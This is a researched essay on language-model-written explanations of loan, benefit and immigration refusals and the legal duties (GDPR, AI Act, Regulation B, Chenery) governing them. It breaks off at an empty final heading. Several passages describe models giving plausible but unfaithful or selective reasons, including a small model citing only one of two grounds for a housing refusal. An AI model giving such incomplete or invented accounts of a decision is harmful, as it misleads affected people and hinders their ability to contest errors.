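# Language-model explanations of decisions, written for the people the decisions affect

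## The decision, the explanation and the affected person

An organisation that refuses someone a loan, a benefit or a visa usually writes to that person and gives reasons. Officials used to write these letters themselves or assemble them from standard paragraphs. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a fluent letter about one person's case in seconds. But the reasons in the letter may not be the ones that produced the decision, and the person who receives it would find it hard to tell.

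The affected person is the person the decision is about, and the explanation is written for her. She is usually not the model's user, because someone else wrote the prompt, chose the system and supplied the data. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank or a government agency, that uses the system to make the decision and is accountable for it. The explainer is whoever or whatever writes the explanation, which may be the system that made the decision, a second system or a human official. A stated reason is a fact or rule that the explanation cites as a ground for the decision.

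### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a language model reads the file, decides, and writes a self-explanation, which is an explanation of its own decision. Many models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. This is generated text too and needs the same checking, even though it looks like a record of how the model decided. The model computes the decision using billions of numerical weights, and the deployer has no rulebook to check the explanation against.

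In other cases, a rule system or a scoring model makes the decision, and a language model only puts the result into words. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this arrangement with rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Because the rules are exact, anyone who has them can work out which facts led to a refusal and which changes would have reversed it. A scoring model is harder to interpret, but the deployer can still rerun it with different inputs. The quality of the explanation depends heavily on what information the language model receives. In some of the paper's tests, the model received the request and the outcome but not the rules, and a model in that position can only guess the reasons for the decision.

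A human official may also make the decision and leave the writing to a model. The grounds are whatever the official relied on, but the model has only the file and the official's notes, so it can easily give a reason the official never had. The official can catch this by reading the draft closely, provided she made up her mind beforehand. If the model drafts first and the official then signs, the process, whatever the deployer calls it, is much closer to one in which the model both decides and explains.

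### One refusal and four letters

Joan Petrie, an invented applicant, asks a lender for $12,000 over four years to replace her car. She takes home $3,000 a month and pays $1,050 a month on other debts. The new loan would add $300 a month. She started her current job seven months ago and missed a credit card payment fourteen months ago.

The lender uses a rule system. One rule refuses anyone whose debt payments, with the new loan, would exceed 40% of take-home pay, and Petrie's would reach 45%. Another refuses anyone with less than twelve months in the current job. Each rule is enough to refuse her without the other, and she meets all the lender's other conditions. No rule takes account of missed payments. A language model then writes the letter, which might read:

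> We refused your application for two reasons. With this loan, your debt payments would take 45% of your monthly take-home pay, and our limit is 40%. You have also been in your job for seven months, and we require twelve. Either reason alone would have led us to refuse.

This letter is faithful and plausible. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. The two can come apart completely:

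> We refused your application because you missed a credit card payment within the last two years. We look for a steady record of repayment before we agree to new borrowing.

Petrie did miss the payment, and many lenders would count it against her, but this lender's system didn't use it. The letter is plausible but unfaithful, and nothing in it would make her suspicious. If she waits ten months for the missed payment to fall outside the two-year window, she will have been in her job long enough by then, but the lender will refuse her again because of her debts. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis on how to produce and evaluate such explanations, that an explanation can be readable and persuasive and still not match the process that produced the decision.

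> Your application did not satisfy lending criteria 4.2 and 7.1. We are therefore unable to proceed.

Suppose that 4.2 and 7.1 are the debt rule and the employment rule. The letter is then faithful but useless to Petrie, who has never seen the criteria. Sun treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user achieve an intended goal, as separate from the other two qualities. Utility depends on the reader, and a compliance officer with the lender's rulebook open would have no trouble using this letter.

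> We refused your application because, with this loan, your debt payments would take 45% of your monthly take-home pay. Our limit is 40%.

The letter is true, and the debt rule did apply, but the letter gives only some of the reasons for the refusal. Petrie clears a card, brings her payments under the limit, applies again the next month, and is refused a second time, because of her job.

Arunkumar V found a language model doing the same thing with US public housing rules. A family in one test case had assets above the limit and also owned a home it could live in, and either fact barred it from public housing. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, gave only the assets as the reason and cited the correct regulation. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets and then be denied again because of the home. The model had been prompted to write a few sentences for an audit log, so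 it was not writing to the family. But if a deployer pasted those sentences into a letter, the family would receive an incomplete explanation that would pass the usual tests of faithfulness.

Persuasiveness is the degree to which an explanation leads its reader to accept the decision. The lender could add this sentence to any of the four letters: "We know this is disappointing, but our decision protects you from borrowing more than you can comfortably repay." The sentence gives no information about why the system refused Petrie. If it makes her less likely to complain, the letter is more persuasive but no more faithful. Persuasiveness also differs from plausibility, since Petrie might find the first letter reasonable and still contest the refusal.

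A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Petrie's would read: "Had your existing debt payments been $900 a month or less, and had you been in your job for twelve months, we would have approved this loan." Both conditions are necessary. A reader of the selective letter would naturally infer, wrongly, that meeting the first would have been enough.

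Her next step depends on whether the lender has its facts right. If it does, she can seek recourse, which means changing her situation so that a future decision comes out differently. In her case, she would cut her monthly debt payments by $150 and wait five months. But suppose the $1,050 includes $200 for a loan she has already repaid, and she has worked for the same employer for three years, but the lender counted from the date of a new contract. Then neither ground holds, and she can contest the refusal, which means demanding that the lender review the past decision and revoke it. If she had only the selective letter, she would correct the debt figure but never learn of the mistake about her job.

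These letters are easy to sort because the lender's rules are known. If a language model had decided from Petrie's file, nobody could use a rulebook to check whether the missed payment had counted against her. With a loan officer, the answer would be in the officer's notes, provided they were good enough.

### Documented uses

Two government cases have left enough of a public trail to separate what is confirmed from what people suspect.

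Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) handles appeals over unemployment benefits. A referee employed by the state holds a hearing and issues a written decision. The department started working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The resulting tool compares the hearing transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then gives the referee a recommended decision. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool can recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and it gives its analysis with the recommendation.

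The fullest account is The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, from March 2026. The tool produces a ruling, which the referee must sign off on. Claimants do not have to consent. Under the contract, which the state approved in August 2024, state workers had to find the tool's decisions correct nine times out of ten for it to meet the standard. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed. Such errors matter as much for the explanation as for the outcome, because a claimant can rightly lose an appeal and still receive a ruling based on the wrong statute, which a success rate that counts correct decisions might not reflect.

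It is less clear when the tool went into use or how well it works in practice. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a 2025 technology award, reported that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75%. Yet in March 2026 The Nevada Independent still described its use as planned for "the coming weeks", so the 75% figure is very unlikely to describe live appeals. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in the same outlet, describes the tool as already rolled out, but a column is weaker evidence than a news report or a statement from the department.

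The department says referees keep full authority over every decision. Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes and that human review would add 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A referee who has heard the witnesses and formed a view can use the review time to check the draft against that view, but a referee who starts from the draft is approving the model's explanation of its own decision. This difference could affect the claimant in court, where, as *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out, a judge cannot substitute the court's own judgment for the referee's.

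In February 2026 Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University, on the ground that her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The duties listed in the refusal letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels. Powell (2026), in *When AI gets it wrong*, a lawyer's column that relays the Toronto Star's original report, writes that Adé had never done such work or described it in her application. The letter also carried a disclaimer about generative AI, apparently the department's first in a refusal. According to the Star's summary, quoted in haroldbasset's Slashdot post *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the disclaimer stated that an officer had verified all generated content and that generative AI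 "was not used to make or recommend a decision". IRCC reopened the file after Adé's lawyer asked it to reconsider.

The false duties, the disclaimer and the reopening are all on record, though mostly through accounts of one newspaper's reporting. Her lawyer inferred that a model invented the duties, which is a natural inference. But Moving2Canada (2026), a commercial immigration site, notes that the department had assessed her against a different occupation code from the one in her application, and a mix-up over codes, by a person or by software, might also explain the paragraph. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) reports that IRCC maintains a human officer made the decision and generative AI played no part in it. "I would love to see what the officer saw," the lawyer said. Without that, nobody outside the department can tell how the letter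 was produced.

IRCC's own policies do not settle it. A briefing note for ministers, IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, rules out generative AI in support of decisions on applications, and the department's public list of its tools, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, includes no generative AI. However, IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in the month of Adé's refusal, mentions internal guidelines for using generative AI in application processing. It also classes summaries and document production as administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". That classification needs qualifying, because an officer who reads a summary that gets the applicant's job wrong, and refuses her because of it, has based the decision on the summary. In *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026), Karina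 Juma, a co-founder of a group that monitors these tools, similarly objects that a tool is in effect making a recommendation if it presents information in a way that leads to a certain outcome.

Other suspicions have weaker evidence behind them. Daily Hive, a Canadian news site, quotes a lawyer who says that the reasons for one refusal carried the same timestamp as the processing of the application. That raises a fair question about human review, but software other than a language model could be responsible. IRCC officers have used a tool called Chinook since 2018. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes it as helping officers organise files and prepare reasons. Most immigration lawyers learned of it in 2021, after a student had argued in court that the reasons for her refusal read as contradictory and even inhuman.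 She was right to suspect a tool, but nobody has described Chinook as a language model.

*How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) reports that insurers are using AI to deny care. This claim is about the decisions and does not establish that a language model writes the denial letters.

An error typical of language models can have another cause. In November 2026, Canada's Federal Court overturned a tribunal ruling that had stripped a man of refugee status. The tribunal had quoted a nonexistent Federal Court judgment on the pivotal question of whether criminal harassment counts as a serious crime. Language models are known to invent case law, but Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports that AI never came up in the proceedings and that the tribunal's parent board directs its members not to use such tools. The man's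 own lawyer thinks the tribunal was careless and misread the large volume of case law it had received.

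## What the law requires an explanation to tell the person

An organisation that refuses someone credit, a benefit or medical cover must often give reasons by law. The required content depends on where the person lives and what they asked for. Most of the rules predate language models and apply no matter who or what writes the refusal letter, so a lender cannot answer a complaint by blaming the model.

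### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows these decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

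If a person asks, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires the controller, meaning the organisation responsible for processing her data, to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Lawyers argued for years over whether this entitled her to an explanation of her own result or only to a general description of the system. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the EU decided that it covers her own result.

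The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company pleaded trade secrecy, and in 2019 a federal court ruled against it. CK still received no further information, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough.

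The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, since the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month.

CK could see that something was wrong because the explanation suggested approval. A language model that has to explain a refusal will nearly always give reasons for refusing, so a person in her position today might see no sign of a problem.

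The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the controller used them. The Court based this on the purpose of the right, since a person who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot contest it effectively. The controller must meet this duty even if the processing is complex. The judgment concerned a scoring system, but this reasoning does not depend on the type of system, so a deployer that lets a language model decide would have trouble defending itself by arguing that nobody can trace how the model reached its answer.

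An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have had to give her a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because they are not concise and intelligible. By the same logic, a deployer could not meet the duty by sending someone pages of a model's chain of thought, even if the text were faithful.

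The judgment allows controllers to explain a decision with counterfactual information but does not require it, though summaries sometimes suggest a larger role. The Court said that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If a controller chooses this kind of explanation, it must be true of the procedure actually applied. Joan Petrie's lender, for example, could not truthfully tell her that lower debts alone would have got her the loan, because she would still have failed the employment rule.

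The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the decision rested on what she was told. The Court gave her less than the expert had proposed. She can check her own data under the opening words of Article 15(1) and demand an explanation of why the company's two results differed, but the Court did not order the company to send her other people's scores. So although she has a right to a true explanation, she has only limited means of showing that the one she received is false.

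Public bodies must therefore do much of the checking, and the Court's ruling on trade secrets helps them do it. A controller that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

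All of this depends on the decision being solely automated. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the right may still apply when someone at the lender signs off on the decision. But if an official makes up her own mind and a model only writes the letter, the person affected has a much weaker claim under Article 15(1)(h).

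In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package of amendments. The change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the package, reported in March in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a first compromise draft among the member states had dropped the change. A blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped the proposal at the end of June, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council will now negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance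 on Digital Omnibus*.

The March draft differs from the October text, and negotiators could restore the change anyway. Until the EU adopts a final version, Article 22 applies as it stands.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI systems, contains a second right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision is not solely automated. Under Article 86, the person can require the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). The right covers decisions the deployer bases on the system's output, so it can apply when an official reads a model's recommendation and follows it.

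Article 86 applies only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education, migration, credit scoring and access to public benefits. It excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of that list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR explanation is available.

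BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, also argues that the judgment in CK's case should guide how courts read it, because both texts use the word "meaningful" and both rights exist so that people can act on what they learn. The argument is reasonable, but Article 86's phrase "the main elements of the decision taken" is looser than the judgment's "the procedure and principles actually applied", and a deployer could argue that it permits a summary. BEUC also wants official guidelines to encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, which Article 86 does not clearly require.

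It is hard to say whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, days after an amending law came into force that postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay chiefly to late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* accordingly gives its starting date as 2 August 2026.

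The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also among those postponed, because they are in Section 1 of Chapter III (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). A deployer could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until those rules apply. The person would reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

Article 111(2) is the bigger obstacle. As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and every system in use today was on the market before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private ones have no final date. The preamble to the amending law describes this grace period largely as relief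 for providers, the companies that supply the systems. That might support an argument that the grace period doesn't cover a deployer's duty to explain, but the article itself contains no such limit.

On the most defensible reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a deployer has a good defence to most requests until at least December 2027, and possibly for much longer if it keeps using the same private-sector system. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this. For now, the GDPR is the better first basis for a request by someone in the EU who wants an automated refusal explained.

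### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The current rule is section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Within 30 days of receiving a completed application, a lender that refuses it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The statement must give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Citing internal standards or policies is not enough, nor is telling the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The letter that told Petrie only that she did not meet "criteria 4.2 and 7.1" would almost certainly be unlawful.

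Most of the detail is in the official comments on Regulation B, which set no fixed number of reasons but advise that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Lenders commonly treat four as a limit, although the comment does not impose one. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Under another comment, a lender that automatically denies applications because of a single negative fact must disclose that fact. Petrie's lender had two such rules and she failed both, so the natural reading is that a letter mentioning only her debts breaks the regulation.

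When a decision is based on a score, choosing the principal reasons is less straightforward. The comments describe two acceptable methods, though others are also allowed. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or for all applicants.

Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of employment and 20 for repayment history. If the lender compares her with applicants near the pass mark, who average 25 and 30, she falls short by 15 on employment and 10 on repayment, so employment is the main reason for the refusal. If it compares her with all applicants, who average 28 and 45, she falls short by 18 and 25, so repayment is the main reason. A lender that gave only one reason could lawfully cite either, as long as it applied its method properly. The accuracy requirement in Regulation B therefore leaves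 lenders some choice about what counts as a main reason, but it does not let them cite a factor their system never used.

The comments also do not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. The lender could lawfully give Petrie that phrase and "excessive obligations in relation to income", both from the official sample form, without telling her that the limits are twelve months and 40%. These reasons would alert her to a wrong start date in the lender's records, but they are poor guidance on what to change, and a short list may omit another condition she would have to meet.

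Two circulars from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, apply these rules to complex algorithms. In Circular 2022-03, the bureau took the position that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender cannot state the specific reasons for a refusal. In Circular 2023-03, it added that a lender may not pick the closest item on the sample form if that item does not reflect the actual reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so it is worth checking whether it still supports either circular before citing it. A withdrawal would have limited effect, because the circulars only interpret the regulation, and the requirement to describe the factors actually used is in the official comments, which predate both circulars.

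### Health insurance denials

For employer health plans, a Department of Labor regulation lists what a denial must contain, and rules under the Affordable Care Act extend the same requirements to most individual policies and add to them. The letter must be written "in a manner calculated to be understood by the claimant" and must include:

- the specific reason or reasons for the denial, with any denial code and its meaning;
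- the plan provisions on which the denial rests;
- any further information the patient could supply to complete the claim, and why the plan needs it;
- any internal rule, guideline or protocol that the plan relied on, or an offer to send it free of charge;
- if the plan denied the treatment as medically unnecessary or experimental, the clinical reasoning as applied to her circumstances, or an offer to send that free of charge;
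- how to appeal, and by when.

A plan can comply with the regulation by sending a letter that calls a treatment "not medically necessary", cites a clause and promises the clinical reasoning on request. If the plan then uses a language model to write that reasoning, the model will be describing, weeks later, a judgment that someone or something else made. The regulation requires an explanation of the clinical judgment behind the denial, so the model needs the reviewer's notes from the time. A new argument based on the patient's medical file would not meet the requirement.

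When a patient appeals a denial, a plan that intends to uphold it for a new reason must first give her that reason, free of charge and early enough for her to respond. In *Harlick v. Blue Shield of California* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states also held that a plan cannot normally withhold a reason during the appeal process and then raise it for the first time in court.

Since January 2026, another federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programmes and some other insurers to give the doctor or hospital a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation for a medical item or service. The patient may still depend on the denial letter for an explanation.

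### Agencies and the Chenery doctrine

American courts apply a stricter version of this rule to federal agencies. A court reviewing an agency's decision must judge it on the grounds the agency itself gave. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they had bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission relied on principles it believed earlier court decisions had established. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers offered other grounds, drawn from its experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not consider them because the Commission had not based its order on them.

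The Commission then reached the same result, this time giving its own policy reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. Someone who wins on this point therefore gets a new decision, which may well be another refusal. Courts apply the same doctrine to ordinary benefit cases, including refusals of Social Security disability payments, and many states have similar rules for their own agencies.

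An agency that lets a model draft its reasons risks being held to reasons its officer did not have. Kémy Adé's case arose in Canada, where Chenery does not apply, but an American agency that sent a similar letter would have to defend its refusal using what the letter said about control circuits and robot panels. It could not tell the court that the officer's real concern was something else.

The doctrine gives much less protection against a well-written letter that is untrue. Courts compare the agency's defence with its stated grounds, and those grounds with the record, but they rarely ask whether the stated grounds were the official's actual reasons. The Supreme Court did ask in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), and found that the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived, but it had unusually strong evidence. *Chenery* stops lawyers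 from inventing reasons after the agency has issued its decision, but if a model invents them shortly before and cites the file accurately, a court will ordinarily accept them as the agency's own.

### Faithfulness and readability in a model-written letter

Several of these rules require the reasons to be true and also set requirements for their form.

| Rule | Link between reasons and decision | Form |
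|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "procedure and principles actually applied" | concise, intelligible, easily accessible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | role of the system; main elements of the decision | "clear and meaningful" |
| Regulation B | factors "actually considered or scored" | specific, clear and conspicuous |
| Health plan rules | specific reasons; rules the plan relied on | understandable to the claimant |
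| Chenery | the agency must stand by the grounds it gave | reasons clear enough for a court to review |

The GDPR, as the Court now reads it, and Regulation B require faithfulness most explicitly. The health plan rules are nearly as explicit, since a plan that cites a guideline it never consulted has not disclosed what it relied on. Article 86 probably requires faithfulness too, because a false account of the system's role is not meaningful, but its wording leaves a deployer more room to be vague. Chenery requires consistency, in that the agency must keep to its stated reasons whether or not they were the real ones.

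The requirements in the right-hand column concern only whether the person can understand the explanation, and a language model can easily meet most of them by translating a denial code, shortening a paragraph or explaining a clause in plain words. These skills don't help it meet the requirements in the middle column. The letter that gave Petrie's missed card payment as the reason is short, specific and easy to understand, but it would violate both Regulation B and the GDPR because the lender's system never used the payment.

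A compliance officer can judge the letter's form from the letter alone. To judge whether the reasons are true, she also needs the data used in the decision, the rules or model version that produced the decision, and any notes the official made before the letter was written.

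## What a person needs to know to contest a decision

A lender's letter to Joan Petrie can be true, readable and lawful and still leave her unable to show that the lender made a mistake. If the letter gives "excessive obligations in relation to income" as a reason, with no figures, she cannot tell whether the lender counted a loan she has already repaid. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) say that a person can contest a decision if she has information that gives her a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke it. They use "revoke" loosely, to cover a review, a correction or a fresh run of the decision. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it does not have to prove the decision wrong.

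### Contesting, recourse and justification

Justification, as Huang and Grote use the word, concerns whether it is defensible for a lender to use a model on all its applicants. Experts answer that by testing how accurate and fair the model is across many cases, and the organisation carries the burden of proof. Recourse and contesting both concern one person's result. Recourse is about getting a different result in future, and it assumes that the last decision was sound and that the organisation is trying to help. A person contesting a past decision suspects an error, has to find it herself, and faces an organisation that may prefer her not to.

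Advice on recourse should be about things Petrie can change, such as her debts. A complaint of discrimination depends on things she cannot change, such as her race or age, and a letter designed to help her reapply will leave those out. The advice may also mislead her by implying that she needed to do better, when the lender may have been at fault.

Huang and Grote assume, for simplicity, that no human took part in the decision. When an official decides after reading a model's recommendation, the person affected needs to find out more, because the official can misuse a good recommendation or correct a bad one.

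### Which errors a counterfactual explanation reveals

Software usually produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change to a person's file that would reverse the result. There is usually more than one candidate, a difficulty known as the Rashomon problem. For example, one of the two conditions in Petrie's counterfactual explanation was existing payments of $900 a month or less. The lender could just as truthfully have named a take-home pay of $3,375 instead.

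Suppose the lender has wrongly counted $200 a month for the repaid loan. Petrie can spot the mistake from the $900 figure because she knows that she pays $850. But if she is given only the pay figure, she will conclude that she earns too little, since she does take home $3,000.

Huang and Grote make the same point with Aisha, an invented mortgage applicant whose bank refuses her on the grounds that her debts are too high for her income. The refusal might result from a clerical slip, an outdated record or a wrong formula. A counterfactual about her ratio of debt to income would alert her to the error, but she might be given a different one. Their simpler remedy is to show people the record, ask them to confirm it, and rerun the decision if they correct anything. That would catch the slip and the outdated record. It would catch the wrong formula only if the bank also showed Aisha the ratio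 it had calculated, because the figures she had supplied would all be right.

Discrimination is harder to detect. Kyle Behm, a real job applicant with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. He needed to know that employers would have interviewed him had he scored better. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his score but was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, which another applicant with the same score might not have. A counterfactual such as "Had you been white, we would have offered you an interview" might be enough by itself, but an employer has a strong incentive to give a different and equally true one, such as that another year of experience would have got the applicant an interview. Philosophers call choosing among true explanations in this way "explanation hacking".

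One proposed remedy is to require the explanation that best conveys why the decision came out as it did. Huang and Grote think this requirement is too weak, because someone whose race changed the result has grounds to contest it even if race was not the main reason.

Checking for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. Two attributes therefore need three checks. If each attribute has one alternative value, *n* attributes need 2ⁿ − 1 checks, which is 31 for five attributes and 1,023 for ten.

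A lawful ground can also hide an unlawful one. Suppose Petrie's lender had a third rule that rejected applicants of her ethnicity. If only her ethnicity were changed in the file, she would still be refused because of her debts and her time in the job. Huang and Grote write that Behm could hardly build a case if his counterfactual were false. It would be false that Petrie would have been approved if her ethnicity were different, but she would still have good reason to complain. To expose the rule, someone would have to correct the other two problems in the file first and then change her ethnicity.

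The remaining kind of failure is applying a normally reasonable pattern to a person it doesn't fit, even though the decision uses no forbidden factor or wrong fact. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, an invented patient, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and explains that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern is normally reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The explanation about diet lets him see that the pattern doesn't fit him, which an explanation about exercise would not do even if it were also true.

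Even with the right counterfactual, Yaojun has to know a lot about iron, anaemia and his own condition. If the model is 95% accurate, he has to argue that his case is probably among the 5% it gets wrong. The hospital cannot easily choose the right counterfactual for him in advance, because it would have to know where its model goes wrong, and if it knew that, it would presumably have fixed the model.

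### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

Huang and Grote therefore propose that the person choose the counterfactuals. She would put a limited number of "what if" questions to the system, and the organisation would run each one and tell her the result. This would make it harder for the organisation to select a convenient explanation, and it would let her use facts that only she may know, as with Behm's job reports.

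The number of queries is limited to protect privacy. With enough queries, someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information, and the technical protections against this work only if queries are few. Each query therefore matters, and a layperson may not know which to choose. Huang and Grote suggest giving her a summary of the factors that usually count most in the model, and help from a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge.

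Petrie's case shows why the help matters. Suppose her lender has both her debts and her start date wrong. If she corrects only the debt figure in a query, the system refuses her because of her job, and if she corrects only the start date, it refuses her because of her debts. She could easily conclude that neither mistake mattered. A good adviser would tell her to correct both in one query, which would return an approval and give her strong grounds for a review.

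The organisation has to answer these questions by rerunning the system that made the decision. A chatbot's answers based only on the refusal letter would be guesses. If a language model made the decision, its output may vary between runs, so one reversed result would be weaker evidence than one from a fixed set of rules.

Nobody has yet shown that people would find more errors this way. Huang and Grote offer the scheme as one possible form of support and acknowledge its drawbacks, including pressure to reveal trade secrets and an advantage for well-off people who learn to game the model. They leave open how serious these drawbacks can be before they become unacceptable.

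### Whether people have a right to this information

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh wrote an influential defence of a right to explanation. As Huang and Grote present it, the right rests on "informed self-advocacy", a person's interest in understanding the rules institutions apply to her well enough to pursue her goals and to object when a decision goes wrong. Vredenburgh does not expect people to do this alone, and the idea of case workers is hers.

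Some critics object that the right would hold organisations that use algorithms to a standard of openness that service companies, public agencies and even scientists do not meet. Huang and Grote's first reply is that a counterfactual explanation takes little computation and does not require anyone to open up the model. Their own analysis weakens this reply, because a discrimination complaint might need the full set of counterfactuals, which takes a lot. A better reply for loans, benefits and health cover is that the law already requires organisations to give reasons, whether or not they use a model. Giving Petrie the figures in her own file goes only a little further than that requirement.

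Other critics doubt that lay readers can use the explanations they receive. Grote himself, writing earlier with a different co-author, argued that interpreting such explanations takes statistical literacy and subject knowledge that most people lack. Taylor adds that an explanation can miss the factors that made the difference. In reply, Huang and Grote cite work showing that counterfactuals can identify those factors under certain conditions. They also cite psychological research finding that children learn to reason about what might have been sometime between the ages of five and twelve.

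The strength of the objection depends on the error. Petrie can tell that she has repaid a loan without knowing any statistics, but Yaojun may well need a doctor to identify the error in his case. That is a reason to give people help with the information rather than withhold it.

The critics would replace an individual right with other safeguards, such as studying a system's effects on society or having independent bodies approve models, much as regulators approve medicines. Huang and Grote object that this leaves the individual with no role. These safeguards would also miss errors like the one in Petrie's file. A model can perform very well across a hundred thousand applications and still reject hers over a debt she no longer owes, and she is the person most likely to notice the mistake.

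### The norms behind the decision

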